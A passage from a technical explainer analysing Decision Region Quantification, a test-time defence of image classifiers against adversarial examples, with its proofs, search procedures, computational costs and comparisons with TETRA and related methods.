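3. The searches come close to the true highest and lowest confidences.

Schwinn and colleagues explicitly assume a version of premise 1, that training data are more robust than adversarial examples and other unusual inputs. They cite earlier work suggesting that this holds for networks trained to resist perturbations.

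Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020) provide some direct evidence for premise 1 in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*. They estimated the distance from ordinary images to the nearest decision boundary while small networks were learning to classify digits and pictures of clothing. Misclassified images were on average much closer to a boundary than correctly classified ones, after both standard and adversarial training, although the networks usually gave high confidence to both kinds of image. They attribute the difference in distance to training, which penalises mistakes and so pulls the boundary towards misclassified images. But distance to the nearest boundary is only part of what premise 1 requires, because an input can be very close to a boundary and still have a wide region behind it, as the single-boundary example shows.

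The shape of the rest of the region has long been disputed. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) describes an early suspicion that adversarial images were isolated points that only a guided search could reach, and contrasts it with later claims that they fill large, contiguous regions. Thin pockets would be much less worrying than large regions. *Persistent Classification* (2024) describes something in between, where adversarial examples often lie in cones and the network returns the original class outside the cone. A cone is narrow near its tip but open at the far end, so it can be thin around an input without being isolated.

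Experiments on whole regions also suggest that attacked images do not lie in isolated islands. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, took pairs of images that an ImageNet network gave the same label and looked for paths between them along which the label never changed. They tried the straight line first. If the midpoint had the wrong label, they moved it to the closest point with the right one, then repeated the procedure on each half. They tested 1,000 pairs in which one image was real and the other was an image of something else that an attack had pushed into the same class, and they found a path every time. An attacked image was therefore in the same connected region as real images of its new class.

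Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, tested six ImageNet networks. For each network, they made 1,000 loops, each joining four images with the same predicted label, and tried to span each loop with a surface on which the label never changed. All 6,000 attempts succeeded at a resolution of half a brightness step. This is further evidence that regions are large and connected even where a boundary passes close to an image. Small pockets of other labels could still exist, because a surface can pass around them in a space of so many dimensions.

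If each class has one connected region, then the local decision region of a misclassified image is the whole region of the wrong class, which is not small. DRQ can still work, because formula (3) depends only on confidence within one and a half search radii of the input, not on whether the region is connected. So "small" in premise 1 has to mean thin near the input.

Premise 2 is easier to satisfy, but the wrong classes satisfy it too. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, scaled the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and attacked networks trained at each size. Forcing a particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than forcing any wrong label at all, and the difference shrank as the pictures grew. A small distortion can therefore probably move a misclassified photograph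 into the correct class or into almost any other. Finding a candidate point for a class is thus weak evidence that the class is correct, and the choice depends almost entirely on the quantification step. Calibration adds a complication when there are more than two classes, because the nearest confident rival sets the radius. If that rival is also wrong, the radius may be slightly too small to show the full strength of the correct class.

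Premise 3 concerns computation. Finding the exact distance to the nearest boundary is intractable for a deep network, as Mickisch and colleagues note, and any search that finds a boundary point gives only an upper bound on that distance. Imperfect calibration therefore makes the search radius too large. The method also underrates a class if the exploration step misses the most confident point, and overrates it if the quantification step misses the point where confidence collapses. If the errors are similar for all classes, the ranking may stay the same, but a class whose surroundings are unusually hard to search gets an undeserved advantage.

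Even with a perfect search, formula (2) would not fully match the aim of the method, because exploration selects the most confident point for a class, which need not be the most robust one. Suppose the correct class has a sharp peak at 0.95 confidence and, a little further away, a broad plateau at 0.90. DRQ tests the peak, where confidence may collapse, and does not test the plateau. Schwinn and colleagues tried a version that looks for candidate points that stay confident under random noise. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, this version raised accuracy under their strongest set of attacks from 48.5% to 49.6%, and clean accuracy from 82.4% to 83.0%. Their conference slides list stronger searches inside the algorithm as a way to increase robustness.

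### When the premises fail

Formulas (1) to (3) do not depend on the true label. In the worked example with a search radius of 0.4, the worst-case confidences are 0.2 for class 0 and 0.8 for class 1, whichever class the input belongs to. DRQ therefore changes the network's prediction from class 0 to class 1, which corrects a mistake if the true class is 1 but introduces an error if it is 0.

The first concern is therefore a correctly classified input in a narrow region. There is reason to think that correctly classified inputs are often close to a boundary. Mickisch and colleagues found that during training the boundary gradually moves past images the network used to misclassify, leaving them correctly classified but still very close to it.

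In tests by Schwinn and colleagues, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 83.3% of clean images correctly, but only 43.4% under attacks at the standard radius of 8/255. So about 40% of the test images were correctly classified but had a wrong label within 8/255, which is half of the search radius that DRQ uses for this network. DRQ would misclassify any of these images that lay at the bottom of a symmetric dip, yet its clean accuracy was 82.4%, less than one percentage point below the network's own. Most of these images must therefore be more like the single-boundary example, where the search can move away from the boundary into a wide region of the correct class.

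That favours DRQ on ordinary photographs, but it does not protect every correct input. A worst-case search treats all directions alike, so DRQ could overrule a correct answer because of a direction in which real images never vary. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) shows with simple two-dimensional cases that a point close to the boundary can be just as robust to natural perturbations as one much further away, depending on the shape of the boundary around each.

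DRQ can also fail in the opposite way, when the wrong region is wide. If the dip in the worked example is three times as wide, so that u(t) = 0.2 + |t| up to |t| = 0.6, the boundary moves to 0.3. With a search radius of 0.4, class 0 has a worst-case confidence of 0.6 and class 1 has 0.4, so DRQ keeps class 0 even if it is wrong. An attacker who knows about DRQ will look for inputs in wide wrong regions.

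### What Schwinn and colleagues prove

The mathematical analysis covers two classes. As in the worked example, u(x) is the confidence in class 1, but the input x can now have any number of values. Within the search radius ε, u is lowest at the candidate point x̃_0 and highest at x̃_1. The quantification step then finds x̂_0, where u is highest around x̃_0, and x̂_1, where u is lowest around x̃_1. The worst-case confidence is therefore 1 − u(x̂_0) for class 0 and u(x̂_1) for class 1.

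They combine the two into one score, u_DRQ(x), which equals u(x̂_0) if u(x̂_0) ≤ 1 − u(x̂_1), and u(x̂_1) otherwise. They round the score to get the label, rounding exactly one half up to 1. This assigns class 1 in the tie above, which formula (3) does not resolve.

Rounding the score u_DRQ does not always give the class that formula (3) selects. In the worked example with ε = 0.4 and α = 1, the worst-case confidences are 0.18 for class 0 and 0.20 for class 1. Formula (3) selects class 1, but u_DRQ is 0.20, which rounds to class 0. The two rules disagree whenever both worst-case confidences are below one half.

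Proposition A.1 shows that increasing α, and with it the quantification radius, cannot raise the worst-case confidence of either class, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. At α = 0, both worst-case confidences are at least as high as the network's own confidences at x. At α = 1, both are at most as high, because the ball around each candidate point contains x.

**Proposition A.3** of Schwinn and colleagues covers an input x at a local minimum of u. If u is nowhere lower than u(x) within distance 2ε of x, then u_DRQ(x) ≥ u(x). This follows directly, because DRQ evaluates u only within that distance. For such an input, DRQ therefore moves the score towards class 1 or leaves it unchanged.

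To say how far the score moves, they assume that u is strongly convex within 2ε of x. A convex function never lies below its tangents. A strongly convex one rises above them at least as fast as a parabola, in every direction. In their version, there is a constant μ > 0 such that for all pairs of points x̂ and x̃ in the ball

u(x̂) ≥ u(x̃) + ⟨∇u(x̃), x̂ − x̃⟩ + μ‖x̂ − x̃‖²

The first two terms on the right give the tangent at x̃, and the last is the parabola. The usual definition has half the constant in front of the square, as in *An analysis of the SPARSEVA estimate for the finite sample data case* (2017). In the l2 norm, the condition here is equivalent to a second derivative of at least 2μ in every direction. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains that the definition works for any norm, but the constant depends on the norm.

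**Proposition A.4** then gives a lower bound on the score:

u_DRQ(x) ≥ min { u(x) + g_ε(α), u(x) + μ(1 − α)²ε² }

Here g_ε(α) is the sharpness of the dip, the amount by which u rises within distance αε of its lowest point. The two terms correspond to the two classes. The candidate for class 0 is x itself, so the value of u at its worst point exceeds u(x) by exactly the sharpness. The candidate for class 1 is on the edge of the ball, at distance ε from x, because a strongly convex function reaches its maximum there. The quantification step can move at most αε back towards x, so it stays at least (1 − α)ε away. By strong convexity, u at that distance is at least μ(1 − α)²ε² above u(x).

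**Corollary A.5** replaces the sharpness with its own lower bound, μα²ε². The guaranteed rise is then με² times the smaller of α² and (1 − α)². It is largest at α = 0.5, where

u_DRQ(x) ≥ u(x) + με²/4

At α = 0.25 or 0.75 the guaranteed rise is a quarter of that, and at 0 or 1 it is zero.

This is the main theoretical case for α = 0.5. Schwinn and colleagues also argue from Proposition A.1 that a middle value keeps DRQ from being over- or underconfident, and they report that such a value did well in preliminary experiments. Proposition A.1 is weak support, because both classes' confidences move in the same direction and the proposition does not determine which is higher.

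The worked example supports choosing α = 0.5, but only because of the shape of its dip. With a search radius of 0.4, class 1 leads by 0.60 at α = 0.5 and by 0.02 at α = 0 or α = 1. In any symmetric dip, formula (3) flips the label when u(αε) + u((1 − α)ε) exceeds 1. If u rises steeply and then levels off, this sum is largest at α = 0.5. If u is strictly convex, as the corollary assumes, the sum is smallest there, so α = 0.5 makes a flip hardest. The corollary maximises the guaranteed change in the score, which is not the same as making a correction more likely.

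### How far the guarantee reaches

Schwinn and colleagues do not calculate how large the guaranteed rise can be, so the limits below are derived here from their assumptions.

A confidence cannot exceed 1. At distance 2ε from x, strong convexity requires u to be at least u(x) + 4με², so 4με² can be at most 1 − u(x). The guaranteed rise at α = 0.5 is με²/4, which is one sixteenth of 4με². Therefore

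guaranteed rise ≤ (1 − u(x))/16

If the network gives class 0 a confidence of 80%, u(x) is 0.2, and the corollary guarantees at best a rise to 0.25, which still rounds to class 0. A change of label is guaranteed only if u(x) + (1 − u(x))/16 reaches one half. This requires u(x) to be at least 7/15, or about 0.467, so the network's confidence in class 0 can be no more than about 53%. For an input at the bottom of a dip, the theory therefore shows which way DRQ moves the score, but it seldom guarantees a correction.

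In the l-infinity norm the limit is much tighter. Suppose we start at x and change one pixel value at a time by 2ε, each time choosing the direction, up or down, in which u does not slope downward. By strong convexity, each change raises u by at least 4με². After all d changes, u has risen by at least 4dμε², but the point is still within l-infinity distance 2ε of x. The guaranteed rise is therefore at most (1 − u(x))/(16d). For a CIFAR-10 image, d is 3,072, so an input with u(x) = 0.2 has a guaranteed rise of less than 0.00002. Sidford and Tian (2018) state the general result in *Coordinate Methods for Accelerating ℓ∞ Regression and Faster Approximate Maximum Flow*. A function that is strongly convex in the l-infinity norm, with constant 1 in the usual definition, must vary by at least n/2 over the cube [−1, 1]^n.

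These limits apply to the guarantee, which DRQ might exceed, but convexity also limits the algorithm itself. If the line from x through any point within ε/2 of x is extended to distance 2ε, that point lies at most a quarter of the way along it, so convexity keeps u at that point at or below ¾u(x) + ¼. Class 0 therefore has a worst-case confidence of at least ¾(1 − u(x)). The same bound on u applies to the midpoint between x and the candidate for class 1. This midpoint lies within the quantification radius of that candidate, so class 1 has a worst-case confidence of at most ¾u(x) + ¼. Class 1 can win only if u(x) is above one third. Where the assumptions of Proposition A.4 hold, DRQ with α = 0.5 therefore never changes a prediction that the network makes with a confidence of two thirds or more.

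Under those assumptions, Decision Region Quantification with a calibrated radius never overrules an answer. If c is the network's own confidence, u reaches at most 1 − u(x) within the search radius. By convexity, u stays below one half at any point within ε/2 of x, because that point is at most halfway to one where u equals 1 − u(x). The same holds at the midpoint between x and the candidate for class 1. Class 0 therefore ends up with more than 50% and class 1 with less.

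This may partly explain why DRQ made no considerable difference on networks trained without adversarial training or extra data augmentation. Schwinn and colleagues found that the calibrated radii for these networks were orders of magnitude smaller than for adversarially trained ones. Confidence may not level off over such short distances. They suggest that a network needs some robustness of its own before DRQ can help.

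Real networks probably do not satisfy the convexity assumption over longer distances. If u were convex, the inputs assigned to class 0 in the ball would form a convex set, whose boundary can bend only one way. Fawzi and colleagues measured the curvature of the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two small networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and bent both ways in the others. This evidence is indirect because they measured near natural images, not at the bottom of dips.

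The worked example also breaks the convexity assumption, which is why its label flips. Confidence in class 1 climbs quickly to 0.8 and then levels off, which a convex function cannot do. Class 1 gets its worst-case score of 0.8 from a wide, nearly flat region of high confidence, which the propositions do not cover.

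## How the three steps are computed and what they cost

Schwinn and colleagues approximate formulas (1) to (3) using attacks that other researchers developed to mislead networks. Running these attacks on one CIFAR-10 image takes about 400 forward and 400 backward passes through the network, whereas ordinary classification takes one forward pass. The amount of computation grows with the number of classes, and the most obvious ways of reducing it create weaknesses that an attacker can exploit.

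### Finding the search radius

Calibration uses the Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*. PGD searches a ball of fixed radius for the most damaging point. FMN looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, so it has to adjust the radius as it goes. It tracks the lead of the original class y, measured in logits:

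D(x) = z_y(x) − max_{j≠y} z_j(x)

The lead is positive while the network predicts y and negative once another class scores higher. An attacker would use the true class for y, but a defender does not know it, so DRQ has to use the network's own prediction.

Each iteration first updates ε, the size that the perturbation δ may have:

- If no point with a different label has turned up yet, ε becomes ‖δ‖_p + D/‖∇D‖_q. The fraction estimates the remaining distance to the boundary, on the assumption that the lead falls in a straight line.
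- If such a point has turned up but the current point has label y again, ε grows by a small factor, 1 + γ.
- If the current point has a different label, ε shrinks by the factor 1 − γ, or to the size of the smallest successful perturbation so far if that is smaller.

FMN then moves δ one step in the direction that lowers the lead, projects it back into the ball of radius ε and clips the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. The point therefore crosses the boundary back and forth, by smaller amounts as γ decays towards zero. At the end, FMN returns the smallest perturbation that changed the label.

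For l-infinity perturbations, the norm in the fraction is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Moving every pixel value by t in its most harmful direction lowers the lead by about t times that sum. If the lead is 3 and the sum is 100, the estimated distance is 0.03, or about 7.7/255. *HO-FMN* (2024), a version that also tunes the attack's settings, starts with no limit on ε so that the first steps can search freely.

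Pintor and colleagues found that FMN often came within 10% of its 1,000-step result after 10 to 30 steps and rarely needed more than 100. Each FMN step takes one gradient, however many classes there are. FAB, the minimum-perturbation attack in AutoAttack, estimates the distance to the boundary of every class at each step. On CIFAR-10 networks, FAB took 85 to 110 milliseconds per query under the l-infinity norm, compared with 25 to 30 for FMN.

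The original FMN stops at the boundary, where two classes tie. DRQ needs a point where a rival class has a confidence of at least c. Schwinn and colleagues report adjusting FMN to look for such a point but do not give the changed formula. The simplest change would be to count a point as successful, and so shrink ε, only when the rival's confidence reaches c.

In measurements on a CIFAR-10 network trained with heavy data augmentation but without adversarial training, the average radius hardly changed for values of the confidence threshold c up to 0.5 and increased rapidly above 0.9. The softmax function explains both results, at least when only two classes have appreciable confidence. The rival class already has a confidence of one half just past the boundary, so lowering the threshold below that doesn't change the radius. For the rival class to reach a confidence of c, its logit must exceed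 the other class's by log(c/(1 − c)), which is 2.2 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. If this lead grows at a constant rate with distance, the search has to go about twice as far past the boundary for 99% as for 90%, and about three times as far for 99.9%.

The calibrated radius is exactly twice the distance to the boundary when c is the network's own confidence, as it is for networks without adversarial training, and the original class's lead over the rival changes at a constant rate along the path from the input. The lead falls to zero at the boundary, and the rival gains an equal lead over the same distance beyond it.

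### A fixed radius for adversarially trained networks

For adversarially trained networks, Schwinn and colleagues save computation by skipping calibration and using a fixed radius twice that of the training perturbations. This radius is 16/255 in l-infinity or 1 in l2 for CIFAR networks, and 8/255 in l-infinity for ImageNet networks.

The radius of 16/255 matched the average distance to a misclassified point on the network used for tuning, but it is well above the distance for a typical image. Nearly half of the images that this network classifies correctly have a misclassified point within 8/255. Pintor and colleagues found median distances of about 8/255 and 10/255 on two other adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. A minority of very robust images may have raised the average. Alternatively, the measurement may have counted only points that the network misclassified confidently, which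 would roughly double the distance by the argument above.

The radius of 16/255 also has a geometrical justification. Let x be a clean image and x′ an attacked version of it, with no pixel value changed by more than 8/255. For any image z within 8/255 of x, the triangle inequality gives

‖z − x′‖ ≤ ‖z − x‖ + ‖x − x′‖ ≤ 8/255 + 8/255 = 16/255

The search ball around the attacked image x′ therefore contains the whole 8/255 ball around the clean image x. Adversarial training aims to make the network return the correct class throughout a ball of this size. If the attack used its full budget, a smaller search radius could miss part of the ball around x, because the point opposite x′ on the far side of x is 16/255 from x′.

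DRQ's search has to reach past the clean image, to the side away from the attacked image. If the search for the correct class stopped at the clean image, the quantification step, which has a radius of 8/255, could move back to the attacked image, where the network predicts a wrong class. The correct class would then score no higher than its confidence at the attacked image. A candidate point on the far side avoids this because its quantification ball reaches only as far back as the clean image. The search for a wrong class can likewise move in the opposite direction, up to 24/255 from the clean image.

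The argument holds in any norm if the attack and the search use the same one. An attack that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an l2 size of 1.74, so an l2 search with radius 1 cannot reach the clean image. This may be why the l2 version of DRQ barely changed the tuning network's accuracy under attack, from 43.37% to 43.39%. The l-infinity version raised accuracy to 48.52%.

A fixed radius of this size seems to destroy an ordinary network's accuracy. In *Classifier Robustness Enhancement Via Test-Time Transformation*, Blau, Ganz and colleagues ran the published DRQ code on a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training. Clean accuracy dropped from 95.3% to 11.0%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Schwinn and colleagues, who calibrated the radius for such networks, saw no considerable change in clean accuracy. Blau and colleagues do not mention calibration, but a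 radius that was far too large would produce such a drop. Within 16/255, an attack can usually make an ordinary network almost certain of any class, and a second attack can remove that confidence, so comparing the classes gives very little information about which one is correct.

### The two PGD searches

The targeted search for exploration and the untargeted search for quantification both use the cross-entropy loss. On the tuning network, accuracy on both clean and PGD-attacked images rose with the number of steps in either search and levelled off at about 20 steps.

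Schwinn and colleagues fix the starting point of every search, so the same image always gets the same label. Anyone testing the defence with an attack does not have to average over random draws, but an attacker can also reproduce every search exactly.

The cross-entropy loss is a possible weakness because quantification starts where confidence in a class is highest, which is where the loss has its smallest gradient. On very confident networks, the search could stall there and make a class appear more robust than it is. FMN uses differences between logits for this reason, and the same loss would be easy to try in DRQ.

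Exploring the originally predicted class takes 20 of the 400 steps on CIFAR-10, so skipping it would save 5% of the steps. It would also allow the attack mentioned in the previous section, in which the attacker only has to move a correctly classified image close to a boundary. DRQ would then evaluate the correct class at a point chosen by the attacker, while it could evaluate every other class at a more favourable point up to 16/255 away.

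Both searches also need to use optimisation. In an ablation on the tuning network, Schwinn and colleagues replaced exploration with random noise, quantification with the least confident of 20 noisy copies, or both. The table gives the change in accuracy from the network alone, in percentage points.

| Searches used | Corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) | Attacked images (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Both random | −0.10 | −0.75 |
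| One random, one optimised (two versions) | −0.50 and −0.25 | −0.27 and −0.35 |
| Both optimised | +2.03 | +5.85 |

The +5.85 doesn't match the paper's main result, a gain of 5.15 points under the full set of attacks. It equals the gain under one of the paper's adaptive attacks alone, so the whole column may report results for that attack. Either way, DRQ helped only when both searches followed gradients, and every version with a random search did slightly worse than no defence.

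Random noise is a poor substitute for an optimised change because images have so many dimensions. Suppose all 3,072 values of an image influence a class's lead equally. Changing each value by a fixed amount in its most harmful direction adds up 3,072 small effects. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically only √3,072, or about 55, times a single effect. An optimised change is therefore about 55 times as powerful as a random one of the same size. Taking the worst of 20 random changes only reduces the gap to a factor of about 30.

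Random noise does help when it supplements the gradients. At each exploration step, the noise-tolerant variant described in the previous section averages the gradients at several noisy copies of the current point and moves in the average direction. Schwinn and colleagues averaged ten gradients per step when they used the same procedure as an attack. If the variant also averaged ten at each exploration step, it would need 2,200 gradient computations per CIFAR-10 image instead of 400, for a gain of about one percentage point in robust accuracy.

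### Counting passes and measuring time

The figure of 400 steps comes from running 20 exploration steps and 20 quantification steps for each of ten classes. Every step needs one forward and one backward pass. CIFAR-100 takes 4,000 steps per image, and ImageNet would take 40,000. Calibration, where DRQ uses it, would add only 10 to 30 steps at FMN's usual speed. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, a framework for comparing attacks, which counts both forward and backward passes towards an attack's budget. By that measure, DRQ uses 800 passes on a CIFAR-10 image.

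A majority vote over m random points takes m forward passes and no backward passes. Cao and Gong used 1,000 points, so on CIFAR-10 their vote takes about as much computation as DRQ. The vote's computation does not grow with the number of classes, and all of its points can go through the network at the same time. DRQ can search for all classes in parallel, but the 40 steps for each class must run one after another.

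Blau and colleagues timed DRQ and their own defences, TETRA and FETRA, on a single graphics card, classifying one image at a time. TETRA takes 30 gradient steps for each class and picks the class that requires the smallest change to the image. FETRA does the same for only the classes the network ranks highest. The slowdowns below are relative to the base classifier, and the step counts follow from each method's settings.

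| Defence | Images | Gradient steps per image | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRQ | CIFAR-10 | 400 | 117 to 290 times |
| TETRA | CIFAR-10 | 300 | 23 to 127 times |
| DRQ | CIFAR-100 | 4,000 | 686 and 1,380 times |
| FETRA, top 10 classes | CIFAR-100 | 300 | 27 and 121 times |

DRQ slows classification on CIFAR-10 by a smaller factor than its number of steps, presumably because a graphics card can run ten searches at once almost as fast as one. With ten times as many classes and the same two network designs, DRQ took about five or six times as long. TETRA takes three quarters as many steps as DRQ but ran between two and seven times as fast, so some of DRQ's running time probably comes from its implementation, and a better one could be several times faster.

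Other test-time defences are also slow. Croce and colleagues measured slowdowns of 2 to 518 times for nine adaptive defences, and only three of the nine were slower than the fastest DRQ result in the table. Running time was only loosely related to the number of passes. One defence with 41 passes took 46 times as long as its base classifier, while another with nine passes took 59 times as long. Croce and colleagues question whether defences this slow are usable.

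The computation required also limits how thoroughly researchers can test a defence. Schwinn and colleagues used only 1,000 images for each type of corruption and left ImageNet out of their attack experiments. They gave the Square attack 5,000 queries per image. If each query ran the complete defence, attacking one CIFAR-10 image would take 2 million gradient steps.

A method that needs far less computation than DRQ can raise robust accuracy by a few points. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (2021) averages the network's outputs for an image and transformed copies of it. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, adding a mirror image, which takes one extra forward pass, raised robust accuracy from 57.64% to 59.81%. Adding a crop as well raised it to 60.01%, and further crops did not help. DRQ gained 5.15 points on the network used to tune it, but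 the networks and attacks were different, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

### Searching only the likeliest classes

In their ImageNet experiments on natural shifts, Schwinn and colleagues searched only the ten classes with the largest logits instead of all 1,000, which reduced the work from 40,000 steps to 400. They did not do this under attack, because an attacker who knows about the shortcut can try to push the correct class out of the top ten so that DRQ never searches it.

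FETRA has the same weakness, and Blau and colleagues built an attack to exploit it. Ordinary PGD lowers confidence in the correct class, but its loss gives no extra reward for ranking 20 classes above the correct one instead of just one. Their ranking attack, RPGD, replaces that loss with a smooth approximation of the correct class's rank, so PGD can follow the gradient to push the class further down the list. The true rank has no useful gradient because it changes in jumps.

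RPGD was tested on an adversarially trained ImageNet network by measuring the share of images whose correct class stayed among the top k. Ordinary PGD was the stronger attack for small k, but for large k RPGD lowered this share by up to five percentage points more. At k = 20, the setting used for FETRA on ImageNet, the difference was 2.5 points, and the correct class was in the top 20 for around 60% of images.

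Blau and colleagues conclude that the loss is negligible compared with FETRA's gains on ImageNet, which ranged from about 4 to 26 points across their networks and attacks. This is too optimistic, because they measured those gains by running AutoAttack on the base classifier alone, without accounting for FETRA. RPGD tests only whether the correct class remains after the cut, not whether FETRA then predicts it. A full adaptive attack would try to push the correct class down the ranking while making one of the remaining wrong classes easy to reach.

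Without such an attacker, the shortcut does little harm. On CIFAR-100, keeping ten of the 100 classes changed TETRA's accuracy by an average of 0.66 points. Clean accuracy rose from 55.2% to 58.0% on one network and from 59.8% to 62.5% on the other, presumably because the shortcut removed unlikely classes that TETRA would sometimes have chosen.

DRQ could also skip some of the quantification steps without changing its answer. A class's score is the lowest confidence that the quantification search finds, so it can only fall as the search continues. Once one class has a final score of, say, 0.6, DRQ can drop any other class as soon as its confidence falls below 0.6. If the candidate point for a class has a confidence below 0.6, that class needs no quantification at all. This method doesn't use the ranking in the network's original output, so an attacker gains nothing from changing that ranking.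 But DRQ would still have to explore every class, which takes 20 of the 40 steps per class, so it could skip at most just under half of the total steps. Handling classes in sequence would also lose some of the speed of running them in parallel.

### Running the defence only on uncertain inputs

Another way to save computation is to run the defence only when the base classifier is unsure. Zimmer, Andreina and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Gap*, studied this rule for simpler defences. They return the network's usual answer if its confidence is at least a chosen threshold τ, and apply the defence otherwise.

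The defence is designed mainly to preserve accuracy on clean images, and it targets attackers who see only the label the classifier returns. Such an attacker typically starts from a heavily altered image that the classifier mislabels, then blends it with the original, using binary search to find the decision boundary. Two classes tie at the boundary, so neither can have a confidence above one half. The attacker therefore has to make many queries in the low-confidence region where the defence is active. Most clean images have high confidence and fall outside that region.

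Zimmer and colleagues tested three defences: adding random noise, cropping and resizing at random, and JPEG compression. They used two decision-based attacks. PopSkipJump estimates gradients from the labels of many points near the boundary and can cope with random defences, and SurFree follows the geometry of the boundary without estimating gradients. On CIFAR-10 the attacker had 20,000 queries and could make changes of up to 3 in l2, six times the standard radius. These are some of the results for random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 against PopSkipJump:

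| Threshold τ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (defence always on) | 82% | 71% |
| 0.97 | 87% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 44% |

Lowering the threshold to 0.8 restored 12 points of clean accuracy but reduced accuracy under attack by the same amount. Each attack figure comes from only 100 images and has a standard error of about five points, so small differences between settings could be due to chance. Some of the other results vary erratically with the threshold. On ImageNet, the undefended network already withstood PopSkipJump on 97% of the images, leaving almost no room for a defence to improve on it.

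If a tenth of the inputs fell below the threshold, DRQ would average 40 gradient steps per input on CIFAR-10 instead of 400. But an attacker with access to the weights can easily defeat the rule on an ordinary network by running PGD past the decision boundary until confidence in the wrong class exceeds τ, so that the defence never runs. Adversarial training makes confident mistakes harder to produce, but the rule still leaves any that exist uncorrected. Zimmer and colleagues did not test such attacks. The rule would also miss natural errors that the network makes with high confidence, which DRQ might otherwise correct.

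### Shorter searches and searches without gradients

More recent defences reduce computation mainly by dropping DRQ's separate search for every class. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, rank a network's neurons by their importance to each class and use the ranking at test time. The method needs no training, and they describe it as four times faster than other test-time defences. It raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by an average of 2.6 points. Lao and colleagues average over small translations, which also avoids gradients but requires 49 partial forward passes.

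Two of the fastest methods are for CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text descriptions. *ATAC* (2025) uses augmented copies of the image instead of an optimised search. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) keeps the search but limits it to four steps, with changes of up to 8/255. Its defence, MAC, took an average of 0.14 seconds and 0.27 gigabytes of extra memory per image on ten datasets. An earlier method in the same comparison was slow because it needed up to 127 augmented views of each image.

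Four steps would probably be too few for DRQ, because its accuracy kept improving up to about 20 steps per search. If the searches stop early, DRQ compares unfinished estimates of each class's robustness and may choose a class only because its weak points take longest to find.

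## Other measures of how well a class fits

DRQ scores a class by its worst-case confidence around a candidate point. TETRA, which Blau and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead scores a class by how much the image has to change to fit it. *Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification* (Blau, Ganz and colleagues, 2025) presents the same algorithm with further tests under the name CODIP. Robustness quantification, a separate line of work, leaves the image as it is and measures how wrong the model could be before its prediction would change.

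### The TETRA algorithm

For each class i, TETRA searches for a change δ to the image x that minimises

L(x + δ, i) + (γ/2) · ‖δ‖²

The first term is the cross-entropy loss for class i. The second penalises the l2 size of the change, and γ sets its weight. The search runs as follows:

1. Start with δ_i = 0, the unchanged image.
2. Compute the gradient of the objective, which is the gradient of the cross-entropy plus γδ_i.
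3. Divide this gradient by its own l2 length and move δ_i by a step of size α in the opposite direction.
4. Clip the changed image so that every value stays between 0 and 1.
5. After 30 rounds of steps 2 to 4, record the distance d_i = ‖δ_i‖.
6. When every class has a distance, return the class with the smallest one.

TETRA has no search radius, so only the penalty keeps the changed image close to the original. It also never checks whether the network gives the changed image the label i. If the search converges, it stops where the two parts of the gradient cancel, which means that

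d_i = ‖∇L(x + δ_i, i)‖ / γ

The distance is therefore small when the loss flattens out close to the input. This usually means that a small change made the network nearly certain of the class.

TETRA can return a different class from the one the network predicts. Suppose the network assigns 52% confidence to class 0 and 48% to class 1 for a one-dimensional input. As the input moves right, confidence in class 1 climbs steeply and levels off at 98% after a distance of 0.1. As it moves left, confidence in class 0 rises by only one percentage point for every 0.01. With γ = 10, the search for class 1 stops at a distance of 0.10 and the search for class 0 at about 0.15, so TETRA returns class 1.

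### Perceptually aligned gradients

The gradient of a class's confidence has one value for each pixel value, so one can display it as a picture. For an ordinary network, this picture looks like noise. For an adversarially trained network, it tends to show recognisable features of the class, a property known as perceptually aligned gradients. Changing an image along such gradients gradually adds these features to it. When Blau and colleagues moved a photograph of a lorikeet towards the class "toucan", PGD altered the bird considerably, while TETRA changed its wing slightly to resemble a toucan.

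Blau, Ganz and colleagues argue that the distances an image moves towards different classes reflect differences in meaning. In an example from their *Supplementary Material for Class-Conditioned Transformation for Enhanced Robust Image Classification* (2025), a photograph of a salt shaker moved by 0.46 in l2 towards its own class, 3.60 towards "vase" and 11.78 towards "spoonbill".

TETRA does almost nothing against attacks on a network that wasn't adversarially trained. On one such CIFAR-10 network, it lowered clean accuracy from 95.3% to 93.0% and raised accuracy under attack from 0% to about 1%. Blau and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of aligned gradients, but overconfidence could explain it equally well. If an attack makes the network almost certain of a wrong class, the loss for that class is nearly flat at the attacked image. TETRA then moves the image a distance close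 to zero toward that class, and it chooses the class with the shortest distance.

An adversarially trained network's output changes more gradually as the input changes, and a small attack typically leaves the image just past the decision boundary, where the network's confidence is still changing. Returning to high confidence in the correct class may then take a smaller change to the image than reaching high confidence in the wrong one. TETRA can measure this difference whether or not the gradients look meaningful to a person.

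### Where DRQ and TETRA disagree

The two methods give different answers in the dip used earlier to explain DRQ. The network's confidence in class 0 is 80% at the input t = 0. Its confidence in class 1 rises from 20% at that input to 80% at a distance of 0.2 on either side, then almost levels off.

| Measure | Class 0 | Class 1 | Label returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRQ: worst-case confidence, search radius 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | class 1 |
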